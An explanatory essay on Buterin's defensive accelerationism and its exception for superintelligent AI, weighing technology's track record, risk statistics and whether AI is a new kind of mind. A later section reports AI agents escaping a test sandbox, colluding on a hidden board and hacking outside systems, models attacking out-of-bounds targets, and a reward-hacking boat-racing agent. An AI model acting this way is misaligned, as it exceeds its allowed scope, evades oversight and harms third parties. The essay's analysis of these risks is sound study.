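# Why defensive accelerationism makes an exception for AI

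## What defensive accelerationism is and where AI departs from its rule

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a programme for choosing which technologies to speed up. Its supporters want more technology that protects people without concentrating power, and less that makes attacks easier. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out the programme in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. He thinks technological progress has been good for people on the whole and will continue to be, but he makes one large exception for superintelligent AI. In his view, it does not deserve the trust that earlier technology has earned, and people should be uniquely careful with it.

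### The manifesto and the movement that Buterin was answering

Six weeks before Buterin's essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made a simpler case for technology in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that everything good comes from growth, and that technology is the only source of growth that does not run out. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, and cites the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation and vaccines as the answer to pandemics. In his view, markets sort the good inventions from the bad. He calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land.

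Andreessen does not treat AI separately in this scheme, except perhaps as its best example. He describes it as a universal problem solver. He holds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls allowing those deaths "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" as an enemy idea, along with the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold a new technology back until they have good reason to think it safe.

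His list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos, the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic. In a May 2022 tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon had announced effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up all technological progress, including AI. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and make copies of itself, that life arose this way, and that intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence too, since competition moves resources towards the organisations that find a use for them. They conclude that markets should be left to adapt freely, because a regulator who tries to steer such a system works from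 a model far too simple for it.

Andreessen expects machines to keep working for people, but Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and expect that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

Buterin agrees with much of this. He thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too ready to delay or block drugs, and that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm. Unlike e/acc, he thinks the pursuit of profit will not by itself steer development toward the technologies people most need, so somebody has to choose them deliberately. He is also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only if the dominant power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

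Three small pictures near the top of *My techno-optimism* sum up the disagreement. Opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin's own picture shows danger behind us and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. The first view gives people a reason to stop developing technology and the second a reason to speed it up, but only on the third does it matter which direction they take.

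The dispute continued in 2026, when Buterin and Verdon debated it for 99 minutes in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, an episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from Andreessen's firm. The debate was originally broadcast on a16z crypto show as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, whose hosts describe e/acc as pushing progress as fast as possible and d/acc as accelerating more carefully, to avoid concentration of power and loss of control.

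### The general rule

The rule of d/acc is to promote technologies that favour defence, preferably ones that work without a large central authority, and to discourage technologies that favour offence. According to Buterin, the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential.

The underlying idea is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with protecting against the attack. With email, for example, sending a million junk messages costs very little, while filtering them well takes the resources of a big company. Buterin observes that the need to fight spam has left email in the hands of a few large providers, and that newcomers find it very hard to run their own service. Where attack is easy, then, people suffer the damage and also give power to whoever can protect them.

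Buterin thinks this second drawback gets too little attention, and he illustrates it with a failed proposal of his own. He was advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds public goods around Ethereum and uses small donations as a signal of what people value. Some of the money went to Twitter personalities whose contribution others thought harmful, so Buterin proposed that people could also pay to take money away from a project. "Lots of people hated it," he writes. He concluded that communities can decentralise rewards much more easily than punishments, which is why even quite democratic organisations leave punishment to a central board. Defensive technology makes punishment necessary less often. Faster vaccines reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease, and good scam detection in the browser reduces the need to fight over censorship.

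He also takes a larger example from geography. Switzerland gives its cantons great power and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. He sees the open Eurasian steppe, which is easy to invade, as an example of the exact opposite of good government.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains:

| Domain | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
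|---|---|---|
| Macro physical defence | War and the collapse of supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet in Ukraine |
| Micro physical defence | Natural and artificial pandemics | Air filtering, cheap rapid tests, quick vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, proofs of citizenship that do not reveal which citizen |
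| Info defence | Deception, where people dispute who the attacker is | Crowd-written fact checks on Twitter, scam warnings in crypto wallets |

He admits the sorting is loose. Nuclear weapons favour offence while nuclear power favours neither side, and some technologies change roles over time. A few of his favourite projects help people reach agreement and have little to do with defence.

Distrust of central power holds the programme together as much as a liking for defence does. Buterin was writing in the month when OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, without detailing its reasons, and had to back down. He took the episode as a warning about plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

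### Differential technology development

Buterin acknowledges that the rule resembles an older idea. He tells effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that d/acc is a rebranding of their idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, present that idea as the question of whether people could reduce a given risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. People might delay or halt a technology that adds to the risk, or bring forward one that reduces it. Their example is the push for low-emission energy to limit climate change. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, uses the everyday example of the car in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. Seat belts, crumple zones and airbags make cars much less deadly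 without changing the basic machine, so the sooner they arrive, the fewer people die while everyone enjoys the benefits of driving.

One alternative to changing the order in which technologies arrive is to ban the dangerous ones, but Sandberg finds the history of bans mixed. They tend to work when a technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, or when few people want it, and they tend to fail when it is cheap, easy to spread and in demand. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective. Sandberg starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Even if they do, the order can still matter enormously. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great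 epidemics.

The approach requires people to be able to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and to change how fast those technologies develop. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives an example of people failing to foresee the danger. Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber.

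AI was part of this line of thought from early on. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a paper that Bostrom wrote in 2002. Sandberg credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which dealt with the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies. Sandberg applies the general rule directly to AI: methods for making powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI does. On that view, AI is a hard case, but the rule still covers it. Buterin goes further and treats AI as an exception.

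### Where AI leaves the rule

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A tool does a limited step that a person chose, as when an artist selects part of a photograph and has an image program fill it in. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses the steps itself, as when someone asks it to run an advertising campaign and leaves it to make the pictures, buy the ad space and drop whatever fails. "Superintelligence" describes ability, while "tool" and "agent" describe who chooses the steps, so a very capable system can still be a tool. Buterin words the distinction more loosely, contrasting "tools that enhance human cognition" with superintelligent AIs that act independently of humans, and he worries mostly about the latter.

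Buterin departs from the usual d/acc pattern on superintelligence in two ways. He presumes in favour of most technology and is uneasy about anyone who wants to slow it down, but he drops that presumption for superintelligence.

AI also departs from the rule because defensive technology may not be enough against it. After discussing defences such as vaccines, air filters and cryptography, Buterin concedes that all of this "does not yet address the big elephant in the room". He expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, unless a world government grows strong enough to catch every small group experimenting on its own computers. He doubts that humans working tools by hand could compete with a system that thinks a thousand times faster than they do. Better defences may make the coming century safer without settling what happens once such a system exists.

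Buterin maintains that d/acc would still be good advice if the fears about AI proved largely unfounded.

### The argument in numbered form

Buterin argues for the exception across several parts of the essay and never lists his premises. The numbered version below is a reconstruction.

1. Technology's record is good. Over the last century its benefits have far outweighed its harms, as the rise in life expectancy suggests.
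2. A good record is a reason to trust the next technology of the same kind.
3. Superintelligent AI is not of that kind. It is a new type of mind that could overtake the human one.
4. Its failure could be permanent, either because AI systems take over and leave no survivors, or because a few people use AI to run a dictatorship that nobody can ever undo.
5. Even a friendly superintelligence would end human primacy, the condition in which humans, and not AI systems, have the final say over the decisions that shape the world.

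Under defensive accelerationism, people should be uniquely careful with superintelligent AI and prefer technology that augments human abilities, AI that works as a tool, and better defences.

Buterin goes straight from the gains of the past century to his unease about slowing progress. This step relies on an unstated assumption, something like the claim that a good record justifies trust in the next technology. Together, the record and the assumption give new technology the benefit of the doubt. If superintelligence is a different kind of thing, it loses that benefit, but this alone is no reason to fear it. The reasons for fear are the possibility of a permanent disaster and the loss of human primacy, and Buterin means each to count without the other. He calls the extinction story a speculative hypothesis that seems "worth worrying at least a little bit" about, and then tells readers unmoved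 by it that they have other grounds for concern.

Buterin arrives at augmentation by ruling out the alternatives. Caution alone would not lead him there, since a cautious person might want everyone to stop. He sees no single organisation that people would trust to build a superintelligence on everyone's behalf. He thinks a world of many rival AIs keeping one another in check looks unstable, and would leave people as pets even if it lasted. The remaining option is closer cooperation between humans and computers, starting with better tools and moving on to brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a machine. He restated the programme in January 2025 and added policy proposals, but all its premises were already there in 2023.

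Buterin's opponents disagree with different parts of this argument. Andreessen accepts that technology's record is good and justifies trust, but he includes AI in that record. Beff Jezos and bayeslord could grant that AI may become a higher form of intelligence than ours, but they see no loss in that. They predict that people will one day regard the focus on human beings much as we now regard the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Those who find Buterin too lenient tend to share his fears but reject his remedy. He understands the AI safety movement's main message to developers as "you should just stop".

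## The evidence that technology has mostly helped people

Buterin and Andreessen agree that technology's record is good, but disagree over whether it is evidence about AI. Buterin relies mainly on statistics, and he limits his claim in *My techno-optimism* to "those axes where we can measure it". The statistics are good evidence that life has improved on average, but much weaker evidence about whether the next technology could cause a disaster that nobody recovers from.

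### Life expectancy and poverty

Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the global average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 years in 2023. It more than doubled in every region. Lower child mortality explains only part of the increase, since life expectancy rose at all ages. The gain averages about four months per calendar year, which helps explain why Buterin thinks even a decade of delay would be so harmful.

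Buterin's chart covers Africa and eight countries. He notes that the world wars appear as dips in the 1910s and 1940s, and that the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward are visible on a closer look. He argues that better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure far outweighed even these calamities. Our World in Data lists later drops from HIV/AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa, the Rwandan genocide and COVID-19. Global life expectancy fell to a pandemic low of 71.5 years in 2021 and was 73.3 in 2023, according to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates reported in The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026).

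The recoveries look quick partly because of how demographers define life expectancy. They take the death rates at each age in a single year and work out how long a baby would live, on average, if those rates never changed. A famine raises that year's death rates, so the line falls sharply. The people who died don't affect the next year's rates, so the line can return to its old level however many people died. The chart therefore tracks changes in the odds of survival well, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a catastrophe did.

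Some of the data are also rough. The Central African Republic's life expectancy is listed as 14.7 years for 2009 but about 50 for the surrounding years, because the UN assigned the excess deaths found in mortality surveys to the years when the surveys were done. For whole regions before 1950, Our World in Data relies on estimates that James Riley pieced together from a large body of historical work. These problems don't cast serious doubt on a rise of 41 years.

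Buterin says less about poverty. He writes that it is "rapidly dropping" and links to a reconstruction of extreme poverty rates from 1820 to 2017, before the pandemic. He also counts gains that are harder to measure, such as online maps, cheaper goods and access to information that most people could not get twenty years earlier.

Buterin also argues that events have repeatedly proved pessimists wrong when they warned, as people have since 1798, that a growing population would exhaust the Earth's resources. He adds that the warnings themselves did harm, because the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilisation in India.

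In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down but warns against equating technological progress with human progress. Voting and civil rights were among the largest advances in the history of civilisation, and they were social ideas. Progress has sometimes meant giving up a technology, as people did with asbestos and the pesticide DDT. Life expectancy reflects all of these changes, so the chart cannot show how much of the rise is due to technology. It would be hard to explain the rise without vaccines and clean water, or without the governments that paid for them.

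### Version N and version N+1

Buterin's environmental examples begin with the Great Smog of London in 1952. The city's air had been even worse in the late 19th century, when people simply accepted it, but pollution has fallen rapidly since 1952. He saw the last part of a similar change in China. When he visited in 2014, the smog was estimated to shorten people's lives by five years or more, but by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. He also notes that acid rain is easing and that forests are expanding in many parts of the world.

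His clearest example is the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators and spray cans were destroying it. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and the layer has been recovering for decades.

Buterin concludes from these cases that "version N" of our civilisation's technology often causes a problem and "version N+1" fixes it, but only if people work at it. He thinks the ozone layer is recovering because governments acted to restore it. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and led governments and companies to fund the research. He makes this point against Andreessen's "techno-capital machine", which he says solved none of these problems.

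The ozone case supports Buterin's argument well, since manufacturers probably would not have given up a profitable product so quickly without a treaty. The London case is less clear. If the air was at its worst in the late 19th century, it had already been improving for decades when the Great Smog struck. Buterin does not try to separate the effect of deliberate policy from changes in fuel and industry that might have happened anyway.

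Nielsen calls the same pattern a "governance feedback loop", in which worse threats prompt stronger responses. He grew up expecting terrible harm from acid rain, the ozone hole, nuclear war, peak oil and climate change, and in each case people responded with great ingenuity. He thinks this loop makes human extinction less likely, but doubts it would be enough against a ruinous technology that anyone could easily make.

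Buterin calls climate change "a major exception" to the rule that nearly everything has improved over the past hundred years. He cites studies suggesting that a worst case could cut the GDP of the poorest countries by as much as 25%, and that climate change could shorten lives in rural India by a decade and kill an extra hundred million people before 2100. He does not think even the pessimistic scenarios come close to human extinction.

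Buterin gives two reasons for optimism about climate change: solar power and batteries are finally improving fast, and people have solved environmental problems before. The progress in solar power is direct evidence that a repair is possible. The earlier successes are weaker evidence, because climate change has not yet followed their pattern and may never do so. AI is therefore not the first exception Buterin makes to his optimism, but it is the first where he fears that no repair would be possible.

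### Harms that the measures leave out

People can live longer without staying healthy for all of the extra years. The WHO estimates that people could expect 62.8 years in good health in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). That leaves more than ten years, on average, in poorer health. Healthy life expectancy was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level, while overall life expectancy had almost recovered.

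A much larger omission is the treatment of farm animals. Buterin hopes that meat made without animals will end what he calls "the largest moral catastrophe" for which people can justly be blamed today. But factory farming is a product of modern technology, and of the same century of cheaper food that he counts among the gains. Because measures of human welfare leave animals out, someone who gives their suffering much weight could accept every figure in Buterin's essay and still deny that technology's record is good overall. Buterin does not weigh that suffering against the human gains. His answer is again version N+1, a better technology that removes the harm, and here too it would arrive after decades of damage.

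The statistics also miss disasters that almost happened. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that American missiles were on their way, and he correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Buterin himself writes that "humans in the loop have prevented nuclear wars". Because those wars never took place, the life expectancy chart would look the same whether the danger had been one in a million or one in three. So the good record may be partly due to luck, and we can't tell from the averages how much.

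### What a clean record can prove

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a drug and see no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compare such trials, warns that finding no cases does not prove a drug harmless. It recommends the rule of three. If *n* patients took the drug and none suffered a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*.

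The rule comes from a short calculation. If each trial independently carries a risk *p* of failure, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, so at any higher risk a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. For small risks, the limit is close to 3/*n*.

Suppose people have introduced 100 major technologies and none has caused a terminal catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or leaves it unable to recover. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/100, or about 3%, for the risk from the next one. If every technology carried a 3% risk, the chance of getting through all 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The true risk could be far lower, even zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for a single best guess, gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. But the record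 alone cannot rule out a risk of nearly 3%, which would be alarming for the end of humanity. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 technologies without a catastrophe.

Even the 3% depends on generous assumptions. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since there is no agreed way to count technologies. Buterin names eight inventions that people usually compare with AI, from the wheel to social media, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 31% for eight trials without terminal harm. The count also doesn't account for time, and a technology that has done no terminal harm so far might still do it later. For the same reason, the guide to drug trials tells researchers to ask how long the patients were observed.

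With nuclear weapons it makes more sense to count years. Nobody has used one in war in the 81 years since 1945. If we treat the years as independent trials, the rule allows an annual risk of up to 3.7%. At that rate, a nuclear attack within the next twenty years would be slightly more likely than not. The real risk may be much smaller, but we would need evidence beyond those 81 years to show it.

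The calculation also assumes that the next technology is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Even large trials of a painkiller reveal little about the dangers of a new kind of surgery. Buterin regards superintelligence as a new kind of mind, and if he is right, even the 3% limit does not apply to it.

The numbers support Buterin's position better than Andreessen's. Buterin uses the record only to give new technology the benefit of the doubt, and he lets other evidence override that presumption. Andreessen refuses to treat AI as a special danger, and past success cannot justify that much confidence.

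### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Because human extinction would leave nobody to record it, anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived, whether the dangers were small or great. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have killed everyone.

They use the example of a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which some 74,000 years ago may have cut the human population to about 1,000. Let *P* be the chance that such an eruption happens in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is then *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). They set *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1.

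If eruptions struck 500 of 1,000 planets like ours, and people survived on only 50 of those, 550 planets would still have people on them. Only 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance was one in two, so survivors who judged by their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events. If nobody could survive the event, the authors conclude, people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

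Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that collider experiments were safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They prefer an estimate that takes account of when planets formed, which still puts the risk of the worst such disaster below one in a billion per year.

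Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this correction is a mistake. He agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. In the example above, the chance of surviving one period is 0.55, so the chance of surviving twenty is about 1 in 156,000. People who had survived twenty periods would have excellent reason to think that the risk was much lower than one in two. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so people with a long enough record should believe that the true rate of eruptions is close to the rate they observe.

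The idea of an anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from comparisons with biased samples. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from failing to catch any. Thomas answers that this depends on why the holes are that size. If the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish.

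Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on our volcanoes. She could have found the Earth dead, so she can surely treat our long survival as evidence of low risk. A person on Earth who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion, even though that person could never have found it dead. Thomas expects some philosophers to resist one step, because they disagree about whether the number of people who ever exist should affect how someone reasons about ordinary chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though its author admits to a high chance of having missed something.

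Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but his reply gives little reassurance about new technology. Even if he is right that a clean record counts as evidence, 100 technologies still leave an upper limit of 3%, and if he is wrong, the record doesn't establish even that limit. His reasoning works best where the record is very long, as it is for asteroids, but people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. Thomas also says that we have little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. Ćirković and colleagues, who write mainly about natural hazards, likewise think that we can generally learn little from deep history about the dangers people create.

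### When the first failure could be the last

One reader of Buterin's essay raised a simpler objection. Smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer all went on for years before people repaired them. If a superintelligence could kill everyone soon after it first went wrong, people would have only one try, because a failure could leave nobody alive to build version N+1 and fix the damage from version N.

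Ozone is a partial exception to the pattern. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, more than a decade before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. Even so, governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, and the damage built up slowly enough that they had time to act.

The objection holds only if the first serious failure would be fatal, which is open to dispute. If extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains in ability, an AI system that escaped human control might be only somewhat stronger than the systems people still controlled. People could then use those systems against it, along with far more computers and weapons than it had, and would get a second chance. They probably wouldn't get one if an AI system could improve itself very quickly.

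Buterin accepts that a hostile superintelligence "may well leave no survivors", so the objection supports his decision to make an exception for AI. It is a bigger problem for his remedy, d/acc, which depends on people building defences against some dangers before the first disaster. His environmental examples mostly show people repairing harm they could already see, so they give much less reason to expect that people will build those defences in time.

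## Whether AI is a new kind of mind or another technology

The record of earlier technology is evidence about AI only if AI is the same kind of thing, and Buterin thinks it isn't. He calls AI a new type of mind and sees "a serious chance" that it will overtake human mental abilities and become the leading species on the planet. Events in 2026 support a modest version of the claim that AI is a new type of mind, because some AI systems now pursue goals and choose their own steps. The claim that AI may overtake humans is still a forecast, and well-informed people disagree sharply about it.

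### Why the choice of comparison settles the forecast

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin says that people who dismiss the dangers of AI tend to group it with social media, encryption, contraception, telephones, aeroplanes, guns, the printing press and the wheel. All of these upset the existing order, many met opposition, and in his view the pessimists were wrong on balance every time. He then offers a much shorter list: humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, and the origin of life itself. He adds "perhaps the Industrial Revolution", when machines overtook people in physical strength.

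Forecasters call a list like this a reference class, and they predict a new case from how often something happened in the cases on it. Laplace's rule of succession turns either of Buterin's lists into a rough forecast by adding one to the number of times the thing happened and dividing by the number of cases plus two. We can use it to estimate the chance that a newcomer takes the lead from whoever held it before. None of the eight inventions took the lead from humans, so the rule gives 1/10, or 10%. The shorter list has three relevant cases, since the origin of life had no earlier life to overtake. The newcomer took the lead in two of them, but people stayed in charge of the machines after the Industrial Revolution, so the rule gives 3/5, or 60%.

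The lists are too small for these figures to be reliable estimates, but they show that the result depends almost entirely on which list is used. Even a little doubt about that choice matters. Someone who gives the shorter list only one chance in five of being the right one gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%, which is double the 10% for someone who is sure that AI is just another technology.

Buterin's shorter list has a serious flaw, though, because he chose the cases by how they ended. It includes humans surpassing monkeys because humans did surpass them. A fair list of new kinds of mind would also include crows, octopuses and dolphins, which are clever but have never taken over. The longer list has much the same problem, since we already know that people can control a telephone. To decide fairly which list AI belongs on, we need features of AI that anyone can check before the outcome is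 known.

The shorter list also supports some of Buterin's fears better than others. Other species surpassed monkeys and bacteria, but both still exist. If AI surpasses humans in the same way, people should worry more about losing control of their future than about dying out.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) makes a third comparison, between superintelligence and climate change, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He treats them all as cases of a recurring problem, in which a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. On this view, AI is dangerous but not unique, and much depends on whether people can supply enough safety to match the new power.

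### Four marks of an agent

Unlike a telephone, an AI agent chooses its own steps. An observer can look for four signs of this without knowing how the system works inside: whether it pursues a goal over many steps, chooses means that nobody asked for, works around obstacles, and coordinates with copies of itself.

| Mark | Telephone | Autopilot | Coding agent in 2026 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
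| Pursues a goal over many steps | No | Yes, it holds a course and height | Yes, on tasks that take people hours | Yes, if people build it as an agent |
| Chooses means nobody asked for | No | No | Sometimes | Likely, and hard to foresee |
| Works around obstacles | No | Only the kinds its designers planned for, such as wind | Yes, sometimes including barriers meant to contain it | Likely |
| Coordinates with copies | No | No | Yes, in at least one serious incident | Likely, perhaps with very many copies |

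The last column is partly guesswork because nobody has built a superintelligence. A superintelligence that only answered questions would have none of the four marks.

An autopilot is a middle case because it makes thousands of small corrections to reach a result, but engineers decided in advance what it may adjust and when it must hand control back to the pilot. A coding agent works out how to reach the result its user describes, and even its makers can't list in advance everything it might try.

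Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this difference is large enough to change what people should call the technology. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes today's AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He says developers grow these systems more than they make them, by setting up the right conditions for something too complex for anyone to have designed. He compares them to a hammer that comes off the factory line and remarks that it is a hammer.

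Clark expects AI to advance further than almost anyone predicts, and he is optimistic that people can get it to work for them. He also says he is "deeply afraid", partly because of how an AI system played a video game. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about the system, which they and their colleagues at OpenAI had trained to steer a boat in a race. It learned that it could score more by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same target repeatedly, so it never finished the race, and it kept crashing and catching fire. Clark sees the same problem in a modern chatbot that developers train to be helpful, because "helpful", like the game's score, only roughly describes what they want.

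The boat also shows the limits of the four marks. The system chose a method nobody had asked for, but it was harmless because it could not act outside its game. The marks help distinguish agents from tools, but the harm an agent can do depends on its abilities and what it has access to.

None of this requires AI systems to be conscious. Clark says his fears and policy ideas would be the same whether a system was self-aware or only playing the part of a person. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* criticises a similar position in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which treats whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The essay argues that to predict what an AI system will do, we need to know whether it really wants anything.

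The objection seems wrong for chess, since anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them without settling what it wants. It has more force for situations that no AI system has yet been in. Past behaviour can show that a system acts as an agent today, but it is weaker evidence of what the same system would do with far more power.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-known measure of the first mark comes from METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results. The chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half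 the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and reported only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

A 12-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time at work that would take a person 12 hours, however long the model takes. Someone who needs more reliability has to give it shorter tasks. If *b* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results it can score, unlike a lot of real work.

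By 2026 the measure was becoming unreliable for the strongest models. A model that completes nearly all of METR's tasks fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The results also depend on the statistical modelling, which METR corrected in March, cutting the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. So the measure is good evidence that AI systems can now pursue a goal for a long time, but it can no longer show how fast the strongest ones are improving.

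The other three marks appeared together in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and each agent was meant to work in isolation. The agents found ways to communicate, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

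Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that the agents hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in his interview with the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*), says the agents were looking for solutions to the test problems and other hints. But METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

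This was an accident that people reconstructed later, so nobody can say how often it would happen again under the same conditions. It also happened during a hacking test, where breaking into computers was close to the agents' assigned work, and about 500 of them never joined the attack. Those that did were apparently trying to do well on the test, which is far from wanting to rule anyone. Even so, it would be hard to describe what they did as a tool carrying out a step that a person chose.

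The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more systematic evidence of models using means that nobody requested. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI ran OpenAI's models many times in a fully simulated environment and told them which targets were within bounds. In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets through software those targets relied on, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

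AISI could repeat the test, so it could measure a rate and compare models, which nobody can do with a single accident. The newer model overstepped nearly five times as often, so being more capable did not make it more restrained in this setting. But AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking, and no real system was at risk. The figures show what the model may do without those safeguards and are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

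### The case for AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against treating AI as a new species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the phrase to describe AI today, predict its near future and recommend how to treat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with the delay between inventing a method and changing the world with it. After researchers find a new method, companies build products from it, people start to use them, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly in work such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. If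 they are right, a sudden jump in what a model can do in the laboratory would not produce a sudden jump in its effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, yet people today are far more powerful than their ancestors because they have better tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. People can also limit a system's power without making it less intelligent, by restricting its access, monitoring and auditing it, and building in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, much as workers in the Industrial Revolution went from doing heavy labour to running machines. The Industrial Revolution is the one case on Buterin's shorter list where people stayed in charge.

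They are sceptical of stories in which a company gives a system great power and then finds out that it has misunderstood its goal. They argue that a system which misread instructions so badly would fail at small jobs first, and that nobody would then trust it with large ones.

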